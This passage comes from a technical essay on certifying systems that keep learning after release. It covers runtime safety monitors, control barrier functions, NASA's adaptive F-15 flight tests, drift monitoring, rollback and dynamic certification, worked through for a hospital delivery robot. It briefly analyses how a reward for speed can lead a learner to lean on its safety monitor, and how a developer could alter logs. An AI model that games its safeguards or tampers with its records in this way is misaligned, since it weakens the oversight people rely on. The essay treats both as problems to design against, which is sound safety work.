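4. If not, the monitor discards the proposal and the braking routine takes over.

The safe controller has to take over while it can still recover, so the prediction in step 2 includes the braking. The monitor and the braking routine contain no learned parts, so engineers can trace them to requirements and test them in the usual way. Updating the speed model doesn't invalidate those tests.

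ASTM F3269, a voluntary aviation standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to implement such a design. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and surrounds it with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch. The applicant has to define the limits on the aircraft's behaviour and show that the monitor triggers early enough for recovery to succeed. The monitor, the switch, the recovery functions and the data they rely on need the level of assurance the hazard requires, but the complex function can have less. The standard covers aircraft, so the robot's manufacturer can't claim compliance but could organise its evidence the same way.

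### The robot's stopping distance

The robot's change plan assumed a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. Suppose that the monitor, which doesn't wait for the learned models, needs only 0.3 seconds from scanner reading to braking, and that the robot brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared (illustrative figures). The stopping distance is again d = vt + v²/(2a):

- from 1.2 metres per second, 0.36 + 0.72 = 1.08 metres
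- from 0.6 metres per second, 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 metres

Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed from which the robot can stop within a free distance d:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

| Free distance ahead (m) | Highest speed the monitor permits (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1.08 or more | 1.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 |

The monitor enforces these limits whatever speed the robot has learned. The robot would have slowed down for the first visitor in its way, even after learning to drive faster during the quiet holiday fortnight.

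The table assumes that the person stands still and that the scanner can detect them. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop from full speed. A visitor walking towards it at 1.0 metre per second covers 1.5 metres in that time, so the monitor has to brake when the visitor is 2.58 metres away. A child who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead is already too close when the scanner first detects her, unless the robot is driving at 0.74 metres per second or less. Corridors with doors therefore also need a fixed speed cap, set in the monitor, where learning can't change it.

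### Control barrier functions

The Simplex monitor either accepts a proposal or takes control away. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers choose a quantity h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The controller then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Under this inequality, the system can reduce its safety margin, h, no faster than a rate proportional to the margin left. When the margin is zero, the system can't get any closer to the danger. If it starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

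Suppose the robot's distance d from any obstacle must be at least 0.3 metres, so h = d − 0.3. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v reduces h at the rate v, and the inequality becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.3). With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1.2 metres per second when 2.7 metres away and up to 0.6 when 1.5 metres away. In each cycle, the software picks the permitted speed closest to the speed model's output, so in an empty corridor the robot drives at exactly that speed.

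An assessor should check that the brakes can deliver the deceleration needed to follow this limit. That deceleration is αv, which is at most 0.6 metres per second squared here. If α were 1.0, the maximum would be 1.2, more than the brakes can deliver, and the guarantee would not hold even though the formula has the same form. The example also assumes that the controller sets speed directly. In most mechanical systems, it sets a force or an acceleration, which changes the distance only indirectly. As Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Barriers*, such systems need a "high-order" version that applies the same kind of condition in several stages.

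### Reachability and learned barriers

Reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to compute every state from which the worst possible disturbance could cause one, whatever the controller did. All other states are safe, and the learner may act freely among them until it reaches the boundary, where a safe controller takes over. For a robot driving straight at a wall, the boundary is at the robot's stopping distance from the wall. Harder problems need a grid over all the variables that describe the system's state. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 points and six give a trillion, so exact calculations soon become impractical.

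The result depends on how bad the worst disturbance can be, which the system can learn from experience. If the manufacturer knows only that the robot brakes at between 0.6 and 1.0 metres per second squared, depending on the floor, the monitor must allow 1.56 metres for a stop from full speed. If several hundred recorded stops show that the robot always brakes at 0.9 or more on this hospital's floors, the monitor can allow 1.16 metres, which gives the speed model more freedom. When a stop takes longer than predicted, perhaps on a newly polished floor, the safe set must shrink at once.

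This is reachability-based safe learning. It complicates certification because the safeguard now contains a learned part. A cautious manufacturer could let experience increase the certified stopping distance but never reduce it, which would give up most of the benefit.

Pan and colleagues built a barrier that learns in flight and tested it on a 38-gram drone, which flew a figure of eight around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. The drone's controller combines an ordinary physical model with a neural network that learns the difference between the model and the drone's actual motion. The software compares the network's recent predictions with measurements to estimate a bound on the next prediction's error, then satisfies the barrier inequality for every disturbance within that bound. The drone therefore flies more conservatively while the predictions are poor. The network updates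 twice a second, the error bound ten times and the control command a hundred times.

The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the drone's motion and the disturbances are mathematically smooth. An assessor would want that probability for a whole flight, but the definition suggests it applies to each new bound separately. A 99% guarantee at ten bounds a second would then allow one wrong bound every ten seconds on average, though few of those would lead to a collision.

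The safety nets for aircraft collision avoidance, described earlier as a way of checking a network on a grid, also protect the system during operation, because the software checks the table of stored exceptions before it uses the network's advice. Christensen and colleagues point out that this can make even a poor network safe, although the table has to be larger. But a network that learned in use could make new mistakes that the table doesn't cover.

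### NASA's F-15 flights

In 2006, NASA let neural networks learn in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe the flights in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. The networks were meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. To imitate damage, the software froze the left half of the horizontal tail or made the aircraft less stable by altering the control of the canards, the small wings near the nose. The networks received no information about the failure. They learned from the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model, and added corrections to the ordinary control commands.

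The networks could adjust their weights 80 times a second, too often for each version to be tested before use. NASA relied on limits instead. Each weight had a maximum size, and "dead zones" stopped the networks from learning from small errors. The pilots could disengage the system in three ways, and a monitor in the main flight computers could disengage it automatically.

The first monitor was inadequate because it switched the networks off only when the aircraft reached a limit, such as a maximum acceleration, and by then it was too late to keep the aircraft from exceeding it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes a fault, apparently in simulation, that drove the networks' pitch command to its extreme. The monitor disengaged the networks at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

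NASA's replacement, the "floating limiter", monitored the networks' commands rather than the aircraft's response. It placed a moving window around each command, within which the command could change as fast as the control surfaces allowed. If a command kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge of the window and was held to the window's much slower speed. The limiter then signalled the networks to stop learning and, if the command stayed at the edge for between a tenth and a quarter of a second, disengaged them. In the same test, the acceleration peaked at about 2.3 g. In flight, the limiter caused a few needless disengagements during aggressive manoeuvres but none during normal flying.

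The networks did learn. One pilot noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying with the frozen tail, and the recorded weights had changed at the same time. But Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found no consistent improvement across the tail failures. Pitch control generally got better, and in one case the unwanted roll caused by a pitch command fell by about 30%. With the networks on, however, the second pilot experienced roll oscillations, in which his corrections and the aircraft's response were out of sync. He rated sideways control at 7 in two of the three failures, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

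The roll network's dead zone was partly responsible for the oscillations. NASA had added it as a safeguard to keep the network from learning too much from small errors. One weight in the pitch network had made the roll response abnormal, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that a larger weight in the roll network would have corrected it. The roll network never made that change because its errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillations. The floating limiter didn't help either, because it protected against extreme commands and the oscillations involved ordinary ones.

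The pilots were learning too, so the comparison is harder to interpret. When the first pilot flew one tail failure without the networks, he rated the two parts of the task 6 and 5. On a later flight with the same failure, still without the networks, he rated both parts 3.

### What the certification studies concluded

Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace. Jacklin, a NASA engineer, reviewed DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for airborne software, and judged most of its items no harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for other software. The harder items included the requirements and the test cases. Engineers have established measures of stability for conventional controllers, but they have only a rough idea of what a controller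 that adapts to unknown damage should do.

Eight years later, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study sponsored by the FAA, traced the difficulty to the basic idea behind safety assurance, that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. The study, which is not FAA policy, concluded that deciding how far the existing software process applies is extremely difficult for adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific system.

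In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby sees Simplex as a way to get adaptive controllers certified. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the aircraft is from stable flight, and a certified controller takes over when the value gets too high. Rushby would remove this safeguard when the aircraft is damaged, but he thinks an automatic switch for removing it would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one.

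NASA's flights avoided this problem because the failures were simulated. Disengaging the research system gave the pilot a healthy aircraft again. With real damage, disengaging it would leave the pilot flying a damaged aircraft with a conventional controller designed for an undamaged one.

### What the learner learns from a takeover

In the traditional Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over, so the robot would stand in the corridor until somebody restarted it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) changes the design so that control can return to the neural controller, which the system retrains while in service. The paper applies this design to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. The return needs its own fixed condition, such as two seconds with at least 1.5 metres clear ahead. Otherwise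 the robot could repeatedly brake and accelerate along the corridor.

Retraining matters because a learner with a safeguard may otherwise learn to depend on it. For example, the robot crosses a 42-metre corridor in 35 seconds at 1.2 metres per second and in 60 seconds at 0.7. If each takeover adds four seconds, the robot still arrives sooner at the higher speed, even with six takeovers. A reward for short delivery times will therefore favour driving fast and letting the monitor brake. Nobody gets hurt, but the robot stops hard in front of patients several times a day. For the slower speed to be worthwhile when driving fast causes one takeover per crossing, the reward would have to penalise each takeover by the equivalent of more than 21 seconds, on top of the four-second delay.

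The log must also be accurate. If it records the proposed 1.2 metres per second but not the braking that followed, the update rule attributes the safe trip to the high speed. The software should store the proposed and actual speeds separately and mark every takeover.

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) found that pairing a learned controller with a safety controller can seriously reduce performance. It proposes training the learned controller to imitate the safety controller's interventions. In its experiments, this achieved both safety and good performance, even when the safety controller relied on an inexact model. However, the learned controller can also copy the safety controller's mistakes. If a dirty lens makes the safety controller brake for nonexistent obstacles in a corridor, the robot may learn to move slowly there and keep doing so after someone cleans the lens.

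### Whether the safeguard is enough

Once the safeguard is certified, the learner doesn't need certification for hazards that engineers can state in terms of quantities they measure reliably, such as distance, speed, force or temperature. One such hazard is a robot being unable to stop before it reaches someone. A safeguard against that would not prevent the robot from delivering a medicine to the wrong ward, so the assessor has to mark which of the listed hazards the safeguard covers. The assessor also has to confirm that no update can change the monitor's settings or bypass it. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that switching to a traditional system at safety thresholds suits many kinds of AI but limits what the AI can do.

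Even for a hazard the safeguard covers, how often it fails depends on how often the learner needs it. Suppose the monitor fails to brake in one out of 10,000 cases where it should. If the robot makes 60 deliveries a day and needs a takeover once in 100 deliveries, the monitor will fail once per million deliveries, or about once every 46 years. If the robot learns to rely on the monitor and needs a takeover on every delivery, the monitor will fail about every five and a half months. The monitor hasn't changed, but its certificate made sense only for a lower rate of takeovers. The certificate should therefore include a maximum rate, and the software should stop learning and restore an earlier version when the robot exceeds it.

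The argument fails if the monitor shares the learner's faulty perception. If the scanner overstates distances by 10%, as in the earlier calibration example, a monitor that uses it will err in the same direction as the speed model. The monitor would start braking at a reading of 1.08 metres, when the true distance was 0.98 metres, and the robot would hit the obstacle at about 0.44 metres per second. A second sensor that works on a different principle would help, and so would the calibration plate at the charging dock. The monitor should also react to any object in the robot's path, whether or not the detection network recognises it as a person. More generally, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that monitors have no access to the correct answer while a system is running.

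Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. A rover can stop, but an artificial pancreas that stops delivering insulin is safe only for a while, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The delivery robot can usually stop safely, but not in a doorway that an emergency team needs to get a bed through. Its safe controller would also need a routine for moving out of the way, which is harder to verify than braking.

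Harm from advice or language is the hardest to limit in this way. *Science of Safe AI* describes safety for chatbots and treatment recommendations as less well defined than for robots and more dependent on context. A fixed rule can block some dangerous outputs, such as a recommendation that an adult take more than four grams of paracetamol a day. But it can't recognise a permitted dose given for the wrong illness, because that would require diagnosing the patient. A second language model could check the advice, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, and engineers couldn't verify it as they would a braking routine.

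## Monitoring the system in service and keeping its certificate valid

A fixed safeguard can't stop the robot from taking a medicine to the wrong ward, and a gate can't test it on floors that the hospital lays after the test. People have to notice such failures in service, and they need rules for what then happens to the certificate. With a static system, the main worry is that conditions will drift from those in which engineers tested it. A system that keeps learning also changes itself, so its good service record may come from different conditions and, in effect, a different robot.

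### What to watch

The manufacturer has to monitor the inputs, the outputs, the learning itself and the outcomes, because they give warning at different times:

| What to watch | Measures for the robot | Earliest warning | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How crowded, bright and reflective the corridors are, compared with the certification data | The same day | A familiar scene that now calls for a different speed |
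| Outputs | Chosen speeds, calls for a porter, takeovers by the safeguard | The same day | Errors that look normal, such as a tidy delivery to the wrong ward |
| Learning | Distance from the approved version, rejected updates, each channel's share of the influence | The next update | A small update with a large effect in a rare scene |
| Outcomes | Checked deliveries, near misses, injuries, complaints | Days to months | Harm that nobody reports |

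The quiet holiday fortnight shows why monitoring outcomes alone isn't enough. As the robot learned to drive at 1.2 metres per second, it made fast deliveries and had no incidents. But its scanner recorded unusually empty corridors from the first day, and its speed moved further from the approved speed with every update. Either measure could have been used to stop the learning before the visitors came back.

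### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input can be unfamiliar for several reasons, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) illustrate with a traffic sign detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the operational domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may include too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that checks only whether the car is still in Europe would miss the last two cases.

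Standard measures compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists the Population Stability Index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as popular choices. Suppose that corridors were empty on 50% of trips at certification, lightly used on 40% and crowded on 10%, and that the holiday figures are 70%, 25% and 5% (illustrative). The index is the sum, over the three categories, of

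(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

which comes to 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a look and one above 0.25 calls for action. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, here 20 percentage points.

For a learning system, somebody also has to choose which earlier data the detector compares new data with. If a corridor gets 1% busier every day, a detector that compares today with yesterday will never raise an alarm, although traffic doubles in ten weeks. A detector that always compares with the certification data will detect the increase, but it will also keep flagging conditions that the robot has since learned to handle. I would be reluctant to drop either detector, because the certificate depends on the fixed comparison and the engineers need the recent one to find sudden faults.

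Neither detector shows whether a change is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that methods for detecting shifts raise false alarms when the inputs change but performance doesn't. For example, new paint on the walls might trigger an alarm without affecting any speed.

### Stand-ins for accuracy

Accuracy is hard to measure directly in service because correct answers are scarce. If the robot passes a patient at 0.9 metres per second without incident, nobody records whether 0.9 was the right speed. The correct answers that are recorded often come from a biased sample. A hospital that checks only the trips that staff complain about will get a poor estimate of the error rate.

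One substitute for collecting new labels is to reweight old test results to fit current conditions. Suppose the robot chose a wrong speed in 0.5% of quiet scenes and 3% of busy ones in a labelled test. With 80% quiet scenes, the overall error rate is 1%. If only 40% of scenes are now quiet, the estimate becomes 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 2%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains the usual assumption behind such estimates, that the relation between an input and its correct answer hasn't changed. That assumption fails if patients who are learning to walk move into a ward whose corridor looks the same to the scanner. If the system keeps learning, there is a second problem, because the 0.5% and 3% were measured on an earlier version. Engineers have to rerun the labelled scenes on the current version before reweighting the results.

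*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes another approach, which combines a few human checks with many automatic ones. A second model assesses the cases people haven't checked, and comparing its results with people's on the checked cases shows how far off it is. If it finds errors in 2% of the checked deliveries where people find 1%, it overestimates by 1 percentage point. If it then finds errors in 3% of the unchecked deliveries, the corrected estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%. The correction removes the second model's average bias even if that model is poor, though a poor model adds little precision. The method is better suited to a large fleet running one version than to a single robot with 40 unchecked deliveries a day.

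People can also choose which cases to check. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change and uses the uncertainty of its estimate to select cases. This makes each check more informative, but the hospital should still check some deliveries at random, because the method won't select deliveries in a corridor where its estimate is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

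### Forty days to notice

Suppose the hospital checks 20 random deliveries a day and wants to know if the error rate has risen from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The usual approximation for the number of checked deliveries is

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which gives about 793. At the old rate those deliveries would contain about 8 errors and at the new rate about 16, and the alarm goes off at around 13. Checking them takes 40 days, during which a robot that updates every night goes through 40 versions. The delivery robot, which updates after every delivery, goes through 2,400:

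| Rise in the error rate | Checked deliveries | Days at 20 a day | Versions, if the robot updates after each delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 76 | 4 | 240 |
| 1% to 2% | 793 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 2,830 | 142 | 8,520 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,027 | 402 | 24,120 |

Over those 40 days, the robot makes about 48 errors instead of 24. Checking all sixty deliveries a day would shorten the delay to two weeks. If the test is repeated nine times over the year, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

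The calculation assumes that the error rate rises once and stays there, which is reasonable for a static system in changed surroundings. A learning robot's error rate may rise sharply for a day and then fall as the robot keeps learning. If one nightly update produces a version with a 10% error rate and the next repairs it, the bad version adds about two errors to the 20 deliveries checked that day, and the test would probably miss it. The hospital can therefore use the accuracy check to find out whether the learning process is getting worse over a season, but not to protect anyone from a particular version. For that it has to rely on the faster measures, even though they are only proxies.

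### The US Navy's framework

Goodman and colleagues tried to put monitoring, retraining and certification into one design, with the aim of tracking aircraft on the decks of carriers. It works as follows:

1. An ensemble of small image classifiers, the "experts", labels each incoming image. The experts share a design but learned from different data.
2. Each expert's answer comes with trust scores, such as the gap between its first and second choice and the distance from the image to its nearest training example. Another score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and does this badly for images unlike those it learned from.
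3. A manager network weighs the answers by their scores. Its training included images on which no expert deserved trust, so it can also report that none does.
4. A retrainer groups these uncertain images and trains an expert on them. A replacer puts confidently labelled images into the training data in place of older ones.
5. A monitor compares the trust scores with the specification and tests for forgetting. It can warn the users, start retraining or shut the system down.
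6. A predictor generates the images it expects in the future and simulates the whole system on them. From the results, a certifier estimates when the system will fail its specification, and how likely that is.

Each expert has the reserve and active weights described earlier. The active set takes over only after it passes an automatic test and, if the operator requires, a person approves it.

The group tested parts of this on small greyscale pictures of digits, which they rotated to imitate a changing environment. One expert learned from 80 pictures rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. On 1,000 test pictures, its accuracy was 100% at rotations of 10 to 20 degrees and 22% at 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would give 10%. The autoencoders' errors also grew as the pictures moved further from the training range, so the monitor could use them to detect unfamiliar input without labels.

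After the ensemble had learned rotations of 0 to 20 degrees, adaptation failed under one pattern of change but worked under another. When the angle moved by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. When the steps were 5 to 20 degrees, a system that retrained and replaced its data quickly stayed accurate far beyond its original range. Goodman and colleagues call the first pattern fast change and the second slow, but the step sizes alone don't explain those labels. Each result is an average of only three runs.

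The monitor uses the trust scores in place of live accuracy. The scores correlated with accuracy in these experiments, but the correlation may not hold over long service, because the replacer trains the experts on images they labelled confidently. This training can reinforce the experts' mistakes, as self-assigned labels do.

Nobody has reported a test of the predictor or the certifier. Goodman and colleagues left both for future experiments, although their conclusion describes a prototype able to "monitor, adapt, and certify". An earlier slide presentation, *A Framework for Certification of Continuous Learning Systems* (O'Shea, 2022), named the deck-tracking project PATRIOT as the framework's immediate use. The laboratory's paper on that project, *Computer Vision for Carriers* (Goodman, Hing and colleagues, 2023), compares ordinary trained networks and doesn't use the framework. In that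 paper, a network trained only on synthetic pictures of the deck gave no consistent or usable results on real ones, which is a concern for the predictor because it depends on generated images. No later work by the group on the predictor or the certifier appears to be public.

### Going back to an earlier version

When monitoring finds a problem, the first response should be to stop learning and restore a version that worked. To make this possible, the software must have saved that version's full state: the weights, any stored memory, the control settings, the examples kept for replay, the running averages that many training methods use, and the reward and step sizes in force at the time. It must also have kept the log that links each version to the deliveries it made.

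Every version of a small model can easily be stored. A table of speeds for 40 corridors and 24 hours has 960 entries, and a year's 21,900 versions take up less than 100 megabytes. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so the same number of versions would need about 300 terabytes. Its developer would have to save a full copy every night and log the updates in between. Engineers could then rebuild any version, provided that repeating the training gives the same result.

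Somebody then has to choose which version to restore. After a 40-day delay, the fault may have entered at any of 2,400 updates. An engineer with a recorded scene that shows the fault can find the update in about 12 tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. This works only if the fault stayed in every version after it entered. The last version before the fault may be six weeks old, and the hospital may have moved a ward since then, so that version has to pass the gate again under present conditions.

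Restoring earlier weights doesn't remove the cause of the problem. Suppose engineers reset the speed in the quiet corridor from 1.2 to 0.7 metres per second but leave the delivery-time reward unchanged. With a step of 0.1, the speed is back at 1.15 after 22 trips. Similarly, if a faulty scanner filled the replay memory with bad data on Tuesday and engineers restore Monday's weights without cleaning the memory, the robot will learn from the bad data again. The Navy design has the same weakness because returning to the reserve weights doesn't undo the replacer's changes to the training data. Rollback also removes useful learning, such as a nurse's corrections from the same week, which staff may have to enter again.

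Rollback also does not undo what the robot has already done, such as delivering a sample too late. If staff started moving beds through another corridor because the robot was driving fast, they will keep doing so until someone tells them that the robot has changed back.

### When a fleet drifts apart

Robots that learn on site also come to behave differently from each other. Suppose two robots leave the factory set to drive at 0.7 metres per second in the main corridor. Feedback moves the speed towards 1.1 in one hospital and towards 0.5 in the other. After 22 updates, the robots drive at 1.06 and 0.52.

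Once the robots have diverged, their evidence can no longer be pooled across the fleet, even though nothing has gone wrong and each robot may suit its own hospital. If 200 robots run one version for a month without a given kind of failure, their 360,000 deliveries rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 120,000, with 95% confidence. If they have diverged, each robot has only its own 1,800 deliveries, which rule out a rate above about 1 in 600, even ignoring any changes from its own learning.

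Limiting how far each robot can move from the approved version also limits how much the robots can differ from each other. If every robot's speed has to stay within 0.15 of the approved speed, no two robots can differ by more than 0.30 in the same corridor, and engineers can test that whole range. The manufacturer can check that robots stay within the limit by running every robot's current version on the same recorded scenes each night. The shared certificate should no longer cover a robot that exceeds the limit, and that robot should either return to the approved version or get its own certificate. Aviation already separates approval of a type from the airworthiness certificate of each aircraft, and a fleet that learns on site probably needs something similar.

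### Renewing, narrowing and widening a certificate

The simplest way to keep a certificate current is to renew it at fixed intervals, as in the recurrent certification that the FAA has suggested. Nobody at the hospital or the manufacturer can then postpone an examination by deciding that nothing important has changed. However, if a problem starts at a random time, a yearly examination leaves it undiscovered for six months on average.

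Renewal on triggers is faster than renewal on a fixed date. The certificate lapses, or the robot loses some of its permissions, when a measure crosses a preset limit, such as the distance limit or the maximum rate of takeovers, or when a specified event occurs, such as a sensor replacement or a near miss. LEA's automatic demotion works this way, as does the clause on specification changes in Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates. Triggers catch only what somebody measures, and no faster than the measurement allows, so it makes sense to combine them with a fixed expiry date.

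Under both approaches, a certificate is either valid or not. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, instead propose revising the permitted combinations of use and context. They start from a model that lists the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations it has to withstand. Testing then has three stages. Early-phase testing is done in the laboratory and in simulation. In transitional testing, engineers take the system into controlled real settings and look for situations where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the permitted contexts. The system can move back a stage whenever the evidence warrants it.

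Their example is a drone that delivers parcels in an area where a delivery robot drives below. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it has to land wherever it is, and it might land on the robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot is underneath in 5% of such landings and the permitted risk is 1 in 10,000 flights. The drone may then lose its connection on at most 0.2% of flights. It could fly in a suburb where this happens on 0.1% of flights, but not in a city centre where the rate is 2%. The designers can still make the city centre safe enough by having the drone land on chosen roofs instead. The calculation needs only a range for the unknown probability, so they can do it before the drone is built and refine it as flight data come in.

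In a later chapter, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) put more weight on systems that learn after release. A drone might begin with daylight flights over farmland and gain permission to fly over towns or at night as its record grows. Regulators could also restrict or revoke permissions if its performance declined. Similarly, the hospital robot could start in the basement corridor, be allowed into ordinary wards later, and be allowed into the children's ward last, if at all.

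The 2022 article compares this with the way drugs are approved for a narrow use first and wider uses later. The comparison is a good argument for widening permissions in stages, but it suits static systems better than learning ones. Evidence about a drug accumulates because its molecule stays the same. The robot goes through 21,900 versions in a year of service in the basement, so a good record there supports a move to the wards only when combined with an argument about the learning process. Narrowing permissions is easier to justify because a doubt is enough. A sensible rule would let the software or any ward manager narrow the permitted use immediately, but let only the certifying body widen it.

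Both works are proposals and do not report on a scheme in operation. The 2024 chapter warns that "deploy and monitor" is likely to lead to repeated failures, and that dynamic certification could become no more than "deploy and monitor" without better ways to predict behaviour, including simulations with realistic pedestrians. The forty-day delay supports this warning, because a regulator who learns of a decline that late can only narrow a permission that should have ended much earlier.

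### A safety case in three parts

A certificate of any of these kinds rests on a safety case, and an update can invalidate parts of it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. The manufacturer can keep the damage small by separating claims about one version from claims about the learning process and about the safeguard:

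| Subject | Claim | Evidence | After an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | It keeps every protected ability | Results on recorded scenes | Lapses until the gate has tested the new version |
| Version | It chooses a wrong speed on fewer than 1% of trips | Checked deliveries | Lapses; earlier checks count only through an argument about the process |
| Learning process | No speed rises more than 0.15 above the approved one | Tests of the code that enforces the limit | Stands, unless somebody changes that code |
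| Learning process | Only calibrated sensors and identified staff can affect the learning | Channel register, calibration checks | Stands, unless a check fails or a channel is added |
| Safeguard | The robot brakes in time for any fixed obstacle its scanner detects | Braking tests, analysis of the monitor | Stands, unless the brakes, scanner or floors change |
| Safeguard | The learner needs a takeover on at most 1 in 100 deliveries | Takeover log | Needs fresh evidence, because learning can change the rate |

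The claim in the last row is easy to overlook because an update can invalidate it without changing the safeguard. The version claims lapse up to sixty times a day, so the case for safety should rest mainly on the other claims.

Zheng and colleagues suggest similar distinctions for tracing what a change affects. An updated component that keeps its agreed interface may need only a local check, whereas a change to what the interface means can invalidate several claims that depend on it. A shift in the inputs may invalidate the tests that engineers used to set an alarm threshold, even if the system remains safe.

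*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes how software can adjust the confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. The method divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With ordinary counting, 1,000 clean deliveries might give a belief of 0.998, and one violation would lower it only to 0.997. Herd and Heinemann want a violation to count at once, so their rule raises confidence slowly while nothing goes wrong and cuts it promptly when something does. This means giving up exact Bayesian updating, which seems acceptable for an alarm, but nobody should read the result as a probability. They have demonstrated the method in simulation, on a function that detects traffic cones. For the robot, the rule would also have to stop clean deliveries by old versions from raising confidence in the current one.

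*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) already describes confidence measures computed during operation on an aviation platform, intended to inform a safety observer on the crew. The tools to do this at scale are still missing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists as obstacles the excess of incoming evidence, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of common standards. When a claim fails, a person may have to rewrite the argument, but software can at least mark the claim as lapsed and withdraw the permission that depended on it.

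### Who supplies the evidence

Continuous certification gives the developer considerable influence over its own certificate, because the developer's software records the takeovers, its engineers choose the alarm thresholds, and its servers store the logs. A regulator who receives sixty sets of test results a day will read very few of them.

Certifiers already depend on manufacturers' evidence. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts from German-speaking countries, mainly about methods for explaining what a model does. Two of them said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standards, but have no process for checking whether it is correct. Two interviews are weak support for a claim about a whole profession, but if the two experts are right, supplying evidence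 continuously would add to the material that nobody verifies.

Defenders of continuous certification can reply that one-off certification also relies on the developer for nearly all the evidence, and that afterwards the regulator may hear nothing until someone gets hurt. Monitoring produces records that others can check against independent evidence. If the developer has altered 5% of the entries in a log, an assessor who compares 60 random entries with an independent record has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered entry.

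That reply works only if an independent record exists. The hospital could keep the ceiling camera's recordings itself. The assessor could pick the 20 deliveries to check each day and hold a test set that the manufacturer never sees. The software could send each log entry to the assessor as it is written, so nobody can edit it later. These measures need funding and assessors with the skill to use them. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes there are regulators or other independent experts who can recognise good behaviour and enforce it. Where a sector has no such people, a fixed version with an expiry date is the safer choice, because an outsider can at least confirm that the version in use is the one that passed.
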